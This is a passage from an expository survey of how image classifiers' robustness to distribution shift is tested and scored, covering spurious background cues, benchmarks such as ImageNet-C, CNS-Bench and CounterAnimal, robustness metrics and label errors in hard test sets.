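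Now consider a range of classifiers in between, each following the background on a random share w of images and the animal on the rest. In percentage points,

test accuracy = 80 + 15w

reversed accuracy = 80 − 75w

For each point of accuracy gained on the usual mix, a classifier loses five points on the reversed one. But if the shifted test set only weakens the association, so that 90% of the animals stand on their usual background, accuracy there is 80 + 10w, which rises by two-thirds of a point for every point of test accuracy. A plot of these classifiers would show a straight rising line, although every gain came from looking at the background instead of the animal. The line slopes downward only when fewer than 80% of the animals have their usual background.

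Trained models can behave this way. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's colour matched its class 98% of the time in training. A model trained in the standard way approached 99% accuracy under those conditions but fell to 14% when the colours were reversed, while a model given only the shape stayed near 85%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports the same kind of failure on coloured handwritten digits, where several training methods did well when colour indicated the right class and poorly when it indicated the wrong one. Researchers built the reversal into both tests, so the results show that a reversal can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy, but not how often reversals occur in photographs.

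Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular tests resemble the 90% case. The spurious cue still points to the right answer in both the training and the shifted images, so classifiers that use it look robust. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on such cues, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they examined still had the line and so are unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness.

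Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays used to train models to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated. A test set from another hospital might not reveal this problem if most of its patients with a collapsed lung also have tubes.

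The argument undermines the common inference that spurious cues are harmless if the line rises. It doesn't establish that the classifiers on any particular line use such cues, because the line would also rise if the classifiers were simply getting better at recognising objects.

### Subsets hidden by the average

In the cow and camel example, the classifiers with the highest accuracy on the 90% test set are also the worst on the one animal in ten with an unusual background, where accuracy is 80(1 − w). The average hides this failure because the other nine-tenths of the images outweigh it.

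Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, which looks for such groups in existing datasets without knowing the cue in advance. They train hundreds or thousands of varied classifiers and record which shifted images each one gets right. The method then searches for a subset of these images, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with test accuracy. Since trying every subset is impossible, it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights until most are close to 0 or 1. The researchers choose the images using one group of classifiers and measure the correlation using another.

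The table gives the largest subset of each image dataset on which they found a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted images | Total | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of five kinds of object, from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
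| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of seven kinds of object | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole dataset and −0.60 on the selected 77%. For the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

Using a separate group of classifiers reduces the risk that the search found a negative correlation by chance. The result also held, though more weakly, when the two groups contained different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Wrong labels are another possible cause, because in a two-class task a better classifier will more often disagree with a wrong label. But if they were the cause, mislabelled images should be common among those that most classifiers got wrong, and on those images the correlation was close to zero. Label errors also can't easily explain a subset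 as large as 77%, since more than half of its labels would have to be wrong.

The study gives good evidence that the relation between test and shifted accuracy reverses on many images, but weaker evidence that spurious cues cause the reversal. Many of the selected wildlife photographs showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training images. In the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions was only modestly more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). Automatic descriptions of the other subsets were inconsistent.

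Wenzel and colleagues suspect that trade-offs between accuracy and robustness are uncommon in test sets that nobody has chosen adversarially. The OODSelect result is compatible with this view, because OODSelect deliberately chooses images on which the usual relation between the two fails. These failures matter more if a user will meet such images often or if errors on them are especially harmful.

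The reversal did not appear for image–text models applied without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against interpreting this as robustness, because these models were not trained on the source dataset whose cues were at issue, or may have seen all of the public images, including the shifted ones.

### Choosing a classifier for a particular use

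Part of the disagreement arises because test accuracy is used to answer different questions. One is which network design to adopt. ImageNot is a dataset built to be about the size of ImageNet but very different in content. When well-known architectures were trained on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) sets this result against the argument about spurious cues. The two are compatible, because a design that learns ImageNet well may also learn another dataset well, including its spurious cues. ImageNot supports using ImageNet accuracy to choose a design, but a developer who wants to use an already trained classifier on new images needs different evidence.

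Whether to choose the classifier with the best test accuracy depends mainly on whether the cues that worked in training will keep working. If a wildlife survey adds cameras in the same forest, they will probably photograph most animals against familiar backgrounds, so that classifier is a sensible choice even if it uses the background a little. If the survey moves to a desert, or is meant to find animals outside their normal range, the same classifier could be the worst one available.

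A small labelled sample from the intended use can often show which classifier is more accurate there. With 100 photographs of cows away from grass, the object-only classifier should get about 80 right and the background-only classifier almost none. Classifiers with closer accuracies need more images to tell apart, because even with 400, the 95% margin on each one's accuracy is up to five percentage points either way. The sample should also include enough of the unusual cases to score them separately. A random sample from the usual mix would contain only about five cows or camels on the wrong background per hundred photographs, so the background-only classifier would again score higher.

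## How is a robustness test built and scored?

A sample of photographs from the intended use can show which classifier does best there, but not why the others fail. To find the cause, researchers change one nuisance factor, such as the weather or the angle of the object, and measure how far accuracy falls. But each way of obtaining these images introduces other differences that could also explain the drop.

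| Source of images | What the researcher controls | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs | How people take the photographs, or which ones to keep | Clutter, image quality, other objects |
| Existing photographs, annotated by factor | Only how to sort them | Anything that tends to go with the factor |
| Computed corruptions | Type and strength of the change to a given photograph | Very little, but only some changes are possible |
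| Composite images | Background, and the object's size and position | Cut edges, mismatched light |
| 3D rendering | Viewpoint, size, lighting, background | Artificial appearance |
| Diffusion models | A change described in words | The object's shape, or even its class |

### Photographs

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu and colleagues borrowed the idea of a control from experimental science. Paid workers photographed household objects with random rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds, so that a classifier could not rely on chairs being upright or teapots being in kitchens. The 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on these photographs than on earlier test sets.

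Many of the photographs also show several objects, while most ImageNet photographs show one, and the controls did not cover this difference. Borji (2021) pointed this out in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, then drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and ran classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Compared with the higher scores in the original study, the gain was 10 to 15 points. Accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet, though people also found many of the photographs hard to recognise. Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing the clutter, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone.

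Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, tried to separate the factors by selecting photographs instead of commissioning them. They searched the web for odd combinations, such as "motorbike" with "batman", and discarded any photograph that was unusual in more than one way. This left 2,632 photographs of ten kinds of object. They also split an existing collection so that the training and test images had no shapes or poses in common. ResNet-50 scored 85.2% on ordinary test images and less on every unusual kind:

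| What was unusual | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | 78.7% |
| Texture | 76.2% |
| Pose | 73.8% |
| Shape | 73.2% |
| Weather | 69.2% |

An unusual pose lowered accuracy by 11.4 points and unusual surroundings by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 24.5, more than their sum of 17.9. Testing one factor at a time can therefore understate the drop in accuracy when several change together. The figure for surroundings may be too low because the researchers cropped each image to the object before classifying it. With about 520 photographs per factor, the margin of error is roughly ±4 points, so the ranking of pose and shape is unreliable.

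Another option is to annotate photographs that already exist. For *ImageNet-X* (2023), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues had trained annotators compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical images of its class. The annotators ticked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting or another object in the way, and explained the difference in their own words. Pose and background differed in about 80% of the images, so the researchers kept only one main factor per image, the ticked factor closest in meaning to the written explanation. They then computed

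error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the classifier is wrong on those images as often as overall. One vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios just above 2 for unusual texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes such as a rare breed. It was therefore wrong on about a third of those images, compared with 16% overall. Across 2,200 models, the weak points were much the same whatever the design or training method.

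These ratios show which kinds of images are associated with errors, but not why. ResNet-50's ratio for pose was between 0.7 and 0.8, but turning an object is unlikely to make it easier to recognise. Annotators probably focused on pose when the image had no worse problem. Wrong labels could also explain some of the errors. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original ImageNet labels with corrected ones, the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best classifiers did worst.

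### Altered, pasted and rendered images

Altering a photograph by computer gives a matched pair of images, with the same object in the same place. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to every ImageNet validation image. Each corruption has five severities, giving 75 versions of each image. The control is not quite perfect, because saving every image in a compressed format also distorted it slightly.

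ImageNet-C is meant to test how classifiers handle corruptions they have not trained on. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur did not improve robustness to others, so a classifier trained on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions could score well without being robust to anything else. *Larger is not Better*, a survey of this research by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), reports that later test sets added less familiar corruptions, combined them in pairs, or used the geometry of the scene to make blur and fog more realistic. A more basic limit is that applying a formula to an image's pixels can't reveal a side of an object that the image doesn't show, such as the back of a chair.

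Researchers make a composite image by pasting an object onto a background, which lets them change the object's surroundings, size or position. SI-Score, one of the test sets in the survey, varies an object's size, location and angle. Pasting leaves sharp edges and light from the wrong direction, which can also lower accuracy, so researchers need to check how much accuracy falls when they paste an object onto a background of its usual kind.

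Rendering from a 3D model also lets testers rotate the object. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D models, describes a test that shows each object from 12 random views on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. Classifiers scored far lower on a single random view than when they got credit for being right on any of the 12. This comparison exaggerates the effect of orientation because it compares one attempt with twelve. A classifier with an independent 20% chance of being right on each view would get at least one of the 12 right 93% of the time, even if orientation had no effect. Rendering also requires a 3D model for every class, and some conditions, such as snow, are hard to render.

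### CNS-Bench and gradual shifts

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. It can depict almost any class in almost any condition, but adding "in snow" to a prompt only switches from no snow to snow, and often changes the object too. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) increased the snow gradually, using Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 100 ImageNet classes.

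To make the generated images more like ImageNet's, they first fitted a new "word" for each class's prompt to ImageNet's photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy on generated images without any shift rose from 68% to 74%.

They then trained a separate slider for every combination of class and shift, such as "dog in heavy snow". A slider is a small set of adjustments to the diffusion model's weights θ, fitted so that the output for "dog" moves towards the output for "dog in heavy snow". The strength of the shift is the number s that multiplies these adjustments:

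θ(s) = θ + s · θ_slider

At s = 0 the model is unchanged. The researchers kept the slider off for the first quarter of the steps, when the layout of the picture forms, and started every picture in a series from the same noise. A series therefore shows much the same dog in the same position under more and more snow. They made 14 such shifts, including eight styles (such as cartoon, pencil sketch and plush toy) and six weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). With five severities and the unshifted images, the test set has 192,168 pictures.

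A strong slider can distort the picture until it no longer shows a dog, and the classifier would then be marked wrong for a fault in the picture. Dünkel and colleagues filter out such pictures using four measures of similarity. Two compare the picture with text descriptions, one that includes the shift and one that doesn't. The other two compare the picture's features with those of the unshifted picture, using the networks CLIP and DINOv2. The filter discards a picture if two measures flag it.

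On pictures labelled by hand, this filter was right 88% of the time, compared with 65% for a filter that used only CLIP's match between picture and text. Both caught about nine in ten of the spoiled pictures, but the CLIP-only filter also discarded 36% of the good ones, compared with 12% for the new filter. Many of the good pictures that the CLIP-only filter discarded were hard to classify, so losing them made ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. In a user study, about 1% of the pictures that passed the new filter no longer showed their class. The new filter may still favour classifiers related to CLIP or DINOv2, because it is more likely to discard pictures that those networks can't recognise.

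Gradual shifts make it possible to find a classifier's failure point on each picture, the lowest severity at which its answer is wrong. If X(S) is the picture at severity S and c is its class, then

failure point = min { S : f(X(S)) ≠ c }

Under snow, the number of failures rose steadily with severity. In the cartoon style, many classifiers failed abruptly at a severity of 1.5, possibly because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which is a reasonable label for a cartoon.

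Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the rankings could depend on severity. At low severity in the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy of the designs compared, but at high severity it did worse than the others. In the cartoon style, the order was the same at every severity. A developer who tests at only one severity could therefore choose the wrong classifier for a stronger painting style or heavier snow.

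It is harder to establish how realistic the generated pictures are. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's photographs and tested it on generated weather. Its accuracy stayed around 95% up to a severity of 1.5 and fell at severities of 2.0 and above, but it remained higher than on OOD-CV's real photographs of bad weather. The researchers attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as image quality and size, but generated weather that was too mild would also produce it.

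### From answers to scores

With A for accuracy on the original images and Aₜ for accuracy on the shifted ones, the simplest scores are

accuracy drop = A − Aₜ

relative accuracy = Aₜ / A

The drop in accuracy and the fraction of accuracy kept can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that goes from 90% to 80% loses 10 points and keeps 89% of its accuracy, while one that goes from 50% to 42% loses 8 points but keeps only 84%. Reporting both A and Aₜ lets readers compute either score, and also effective robustness if they know the trend across other classifiers.

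Averaging over several corruptions raises a further problem, because fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be the error rate for corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. Since an inaccurate classifier scores badly on this measure even if corruption does it little harm, they also define a relative version, which first subtracts the error rate E₀ on clean images:

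relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E₀] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E₀_AlexNet]

Suppose fog raises AlexNet's average error from 44% to 70%, and a newer classifier's from 24% to 53%. The newer classifier's corruption error is 53/70, or 76%, so it makes about a quarter fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is 29/26, or 112%, because fog raises its error by 29 percentage points and AlexNet's by 26.

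ResNet-50's measured results followed this pattern, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of progress in network design had hardly improved robustness itself. However, AlexNet already misclassified 43.5% of clean images, so it had less accuracy to lose. Some larger networks of the time did improve on both measures, including ResNeXt-101, which scored 62.2% and 80.1%.

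CNS-Bench uses the relative version as its summary score. Among networks of similar size trained on the same data, the score was 0.574 for VMamba, 0.610 for the vision transformer DeiT3 and 0.926 for an older vision transformer. VMamba thus lost 57% as much accuracy as AlexNet on average. The score doesn't show whether most of the loss occurred at low or high severity, and Dünkel and colleagues recommend also reporting accuracy at each severity.

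Another score exposes failures that an average hides. If the test images fall into groups g, such as water birds on water and water birds on land, then

worst-group accuracy = min over g of A(g)

If a classifier is right on 95% of 900 images of birds in their usual surroundings and 40% of 100 images of birds elsewhere, its average accuracy is 89.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably requires large groups, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. With 16 groups of 100 images, a classifier whose true accuracy is 80% in every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 73% on average.

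### A thousand pairs of images

All the scores so far can come from separate sets of original and shifted images. When each shifted image has its own original, a test can also measure invariance directly, by counting how often the answer changes:

flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) ≠ f(t(xᵢ))]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test set, ImageNet-P, to measure how often a classifier's answer changes over sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence, for example, the image might slide sideways by one pixel at a time. They compare each frame with the one before it, except in sequences of random noise, where they compare each frame with the clean image. In sequences where the scale of the image changed slightly, ResNet-18's answer changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. As with corruption error, they divide by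 AlexNet's figure to compare classifiers across different kinds of change. They use the name "flip rate" only for this ratio.

Suppose two classifiers each classify 800 of 1,000 original images correctly and 760 of the altered versions. Both classifiers have an accuracy drop of 4 percentage points and a relative accuracy of 95%.

| | Steady classifier | Unsteady classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both images | 740 | 600 |
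| Right only on the original | 60 | 200 |
| Right only on the altered image | 20 | 160 |
| Wrong on both | 180 | 40 |
| Pairs in which correctness flips | 8% | 36% |

For the unsteady classifier, success on an original image doesn't help predict success on the altered one. If the two were unrelated, it would be right on both images in 0.80 × 0.76 = 60.8% of pairs, or 608, slightly more than the actual 600. The steady classifier mostly fails on the same images each time, so a user could learn which objects it can't handle. The unsteady classifier's errors would seem to change with the lighting.

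Correctness flips are only some of the changes of answer, because a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer. The steady classifier's top answer could change in 8% to 26% of pairs, and the unsteady classifier's in 36% to 40%. A report should therefore state whether it counts changes of answer or changes of correctness.

Fewer flips between correct and incorrect also reduce the sampling error in the measured drop, because images on which correctness stays the same contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. The steady classifier's drop is 4 points, plus or minus about 1.8. The unsteady classifier's margin is 3.8 points, so its drop is barely distinguishable from zero.

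### Keeping only the images that models miss

When classifiers score highly on a test set, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the images that current models get wrong. This can select mislabeled images as well as hard ones, because a correct prediction is marked wrong when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how much these label errors matter by checking the original labels against the ReImageNet labels.

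All 66 supervised classifiers in the study missed the same 1,892 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Among those the annotators reached a decision on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, which is what a maker of hard tests would want.

The reason is a difference in survival rates. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the selection, and f the share of all images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

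θ = π · c / f

Here 11.1% of the original images are wrongly labelled (π), 3.8% of all the images are selected for the "hard" set (f), and 61% of those selected are wrongly labelled (θ). So about 21% of the wrongly labelled images are selected (c), compared with only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. A wrong label thus makes an image about twelve times as likely to end up in the "hard" set.

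Stricter selection increases the share of wrong labels. Keeping only the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified left a quarter of them, and 28% of those had wrong labels. In general, each time the number of remaining images halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Guo also found this effect in ImageNet-Hard, a published test set of images that CLIP misclassified in all of 324 differently zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet's validation set, and for 32% of those, none of the answers that the test accepts is correct.

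ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, is a counterexample. One person labelled a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's answers and found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 they could decide (margin 5% to 16%). That is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. They could not decide the other 60, so the true share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

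The selection rule doesn't explain this result. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet validation images from the same 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. But for ImageNet-A, people then picked out clear photographs of a single object from the selected images, which probably removed many of the wrong labels. Selecting images that a classifier gets wrong can therefore produce a sound test set if people check the selected images.

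### Label errors in other robustness tests

For most robustness test sets, nobody has relabelled every image. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six of them using two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. The two models gave the same answer on 3,541 ImageNet-A images, and that answer conflicted with the label on 14.8% of them. On ImageNet validation images from the same classes, their shared answer conflicted with the corrected label 2.6% of the time. They attribute the difference of 12.2 percentage points, or 433 images, to wrong labels in ImageNet-A.

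| Test set | Images | Estimated wrong labels (minimum) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet (classes shared with ImageNet) | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal (animals on usual and unusual backgrounds) | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |

Volkov and colleagues describe these as lower bounds, since the method misses any errors among images on which the models disagree. The bounds hold only if the two models are both wrong on the same image no more often in the new set than in the old one. That is doubtful for sketches and for photographs chosen because a network failed on them, because two models could easily make the same mistake on such images. For ImageNet-A, however, the estimate of 5.8% is compatible with the 10% found by hand.

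Wrong labels affect scores more than rankings. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 70.5% if ReImageNet's labels count as correct alongside the old ones. If only the new labels count, and images with no valid label are left out, it rises only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model also loses credit for matching wrong labels. The top ten models move by at most two places in the ranking. Conclusions about robustness can change more than rankings do. Across the whole of ImageNet-Hard, the average effective robustness of 22 image–text models went from −3.7 points to +2.1 after correction, although language models rather than people made many of those corrections.

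A test built from images that most classifiers miss is still hard after the wrong labels are removed. Guo took 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and tested 36 other models on them. Their accuracy was 22%. According to two separate relabellings, 444 of the images were correctly labelled and showed no other ImageNet class. The models' accuracy on those was 44%.

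## How much do classifiers rely on the background?

Classifiers often use the background, and a misleading one can make them miss a clearly visible object. In the best-known test with composite images, ImageNet classifiers lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the background no longer matched the object. Reported drops in other tests exceed 30 points, but most of those tests also changed something besides the background.

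### Animals in new places

Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, so all the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera-trap images to test whether a classifier trained to recognise a species in one place also recognises it in another. They trained a network on 13,553 images from ten places in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on images that the same cameras took on other days, and 41% on images from nine new places in the same region.

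To test whether the network was failing to find small or half-hidden animals, Beery and colleagues trained a second classifier on images cropped to the animal. Its error rate was 8% at the old places and 20% at the new ones. Cropping cut the gap from 22 points to 11, but the error rate still more than doubled. The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new places, so it can't explain the gap. The experiment shows that the classifier learned something specific to the old places. This could be the background, since a crop still contains some ground and bushes, but it could also be the camera angle or the light. Researchers still use these images, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which tests wildlife classifiers in a new region.

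### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

To isolate the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test set called ImageNet-9. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Software cuts out the object and pastes it onto the background of another photograph. In the mixed-same set, that photograph comes from the same class, so a bird appears where another bird was. In the mixed-random set, it comes from a class picked at random. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting, so comparing them leaves mainly the effect of the background's class:

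background gap = accuracy on mixed-same − accuracy on mixed-random

ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on mixed-same and 76.3% on mixed-random. The background gap, which is the difference between the last two scores, was 6.0 points. The drop from the original photographs to mixed-random was 19.9 points, more than three times as large. Across five classifiers trained on ImageNet, the background gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points.

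Classifiers trained only on the nine broad classes had larger gaps, from 12.6 to 22.0 points. One possible reason is that telling 116 breeds of dog apart requires a network to use the dog itself. But when Xiao and colleagues trained networks on finer classes, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. Using more training images made hardly any difference either, and they left the cause of the larger gaps open.

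Some backgrounds mislead classifiers much more than the average gap suggests. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background could make a classifier trained on the nine classes name the background's class instead of the object's. Networks trained on images with the object removed were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. More accurate ImageNet classifiers were better at guessing the class from the background alone, yet they tended to have smaller background gaps. A classifier can therefore learn which classes go with which backgrounds and still give more weight to the object. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses the two mixed sets and compares only images that show the same object at the same size and position.

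ImageNet-9 measures how classifiers respond to backgrounds after ordinary training. Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the spurious cue into the training images. Its makers pasted birds onto scenes of land or water, and 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching scene:

| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
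| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained ResNet-50 on these images in the standard way. It classified 93.6% of the test images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. When they left out the 240 training images with an unusual background, only 5% of the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%. Without those images, the training data contain no evidence that the label depends on the bird rather than the background.

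### CounterAnimal and the CLIP models

The background also affects image–text models such as CLIP, which can classify Waterbirds images without training on the dataset. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% of those on land. It recognised 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% of those on water.

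The CounterAnimal test set measures the same weakness in unaltered photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected pictures from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures, labelled each background as snow, grass, water and so on, and ran one CLIP model on the remaining pictures. If the model's accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. This left 45 kinds of animal and about 13,000 photographs. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

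That CLIP model lost 30.2 points between the easy and hard groups, the most of the 21 CLIP models tested. Some of this drop comes from how the groups were chosen, because picking the best and worst of several groups also picks out those where the model did well or badly by chance. The other 20 models lost between 9.4 and 24.2 points. Larger models generally lost less, but adding training images did not reliably reduce the drop.

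ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models, although CLIP models had done better on most earlier robustness tests. Wang and colleagues point out that those earlier tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. But they chose CounterAnimal's photographs using a CLIP model's mistakes, which biases the comparison against CLIP models. Neither kind of test can show which models depend less on backgrounds in general.

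A photograph of a polar bear on grass may differ from one on snow in pose, distance or light as well as background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) estimated how many errors came from the background. They hid one region of an image at a time from a CLIP model and measured how much the model's score for its answer fell. If the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal, they classed the error as background-driven. The model was wrong on 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they classed only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors as background-driven. These make up 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so background-driven errors account for about a tenth of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

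This probably understates the background's role. When two cats look alike, a little evidence from the grass can change the decision even if most of the evidence comes from the cat, and the method would then attribute the decision to the animal. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different scenes. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. An editing model can alter the object too, so the average drop may overstate the background's effect. CounterAnimal's full drop is best read as the effect of everything that changes when an animal is photographed somewhere unusual.

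### The hardest pairing

Making composite images requires choosing a background for each object. Random choices give an average effect, while a search for the worst background may find one that fools only a single classifier. In November 2026, Li tested whether a fixed rule for choosing backgrounds could be hard for classifiers in general. Each pairing in the study matched eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, giving each object a different background, such as "truck on sea". This allows 40,320 possible pairings.

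Li took the images from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and pasted 100 examples of each object, all at the same size, onto every kind of background. Forty ImageNet classifiers then labelled each image with one of the eight object names. Li sorted the classifiers by ImageNet accuracy into 20 pairs of neighbours and assigned one of each pair by coin toss to a choosing half and the other to a testing half. Li used the choosing half to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, meaning the one on which that half's average accuracy was lowest. Li then compared the testing half's accuracy on that pairing with its accuracy on 200 random pairings. Every pairing shows the same objects and backgrounds equally often, so only the combinations differ.

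Pasting might itself change a classifier's answers. As a control, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any testing classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. This check limits only the net change, so a classifier can pass even if pasting changed many of its answers, provided the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

On the photographs used to choose the pairing, 18 testing classifiers passed the check. Their average accuracy was 49.8% on random pairings and 42.4% on the hardest pairing, a drop of 7.4 points. Li had decided in advance to count a drop as real only if its lower bound, the value that 95% of resamplings exceed, was above 3 points. If the pairing had been fixed beforehand, the lower bound would have been 5.2 points.

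But the worst of the 40,320 pairings had been picked using the choosing half's results on those same photographs. Some pairings will look hard only because of the sample, for instance if the 100 pictures of buildings are unusually cluttered. Splitting the classifiers does not remove this kind of luck, because both halves were tested on the same pictures. To allow for the search, Li resampled the photographs many times, recorded how much any pairing's drop could be overstated, and subtracted that amount. The lower bound fell to 1.3 points, which was not enough.

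New photographs solve the problem because they could not have influenced the choice of pairing. Li drew 1,600 more and kept the pairing unchanged. Among the 14 testing classifiers that passed the check this time, accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set of photographs gave a drop of 7.1 points, with a lower bound of 4.8.

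The table breaks down the drop on the first set of new photographs and shows how often COCO's photographs of each object also contain that background.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Drop in accuracy (points) | COCO photographs of the object that also show this background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 | 37% |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 | 2% |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 | 19% |
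| Cat | Grass | 6.4 | 5% |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 | 3% |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 | 18% |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 | 60% |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 | 16% |

The airplane-on-building and truck-on-sea combinations account for about 70% of the total. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining combination lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. The study therefore gives good evidence that a few combinations are hard for many classifiers, but much weaker evidence that hard combinations are common.

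It also doesn't show that these combinations are hard because they are unfamiliar. Airplanes often appear with buildings in COCO, while horses rarely appear with snow, yet accuracy on horses fell little there. COCO is only a rough guide to what the classifiers saw in training, though, and a building on the horizon is different from one that fills the picture. An airplane may simply be harder to pick out against windows and straight edges than against sky. Artefacts from pasting are a less likely cause, since the random pairings are composites too, and blurring the objects' edges changed the drop by only 0.3 points.

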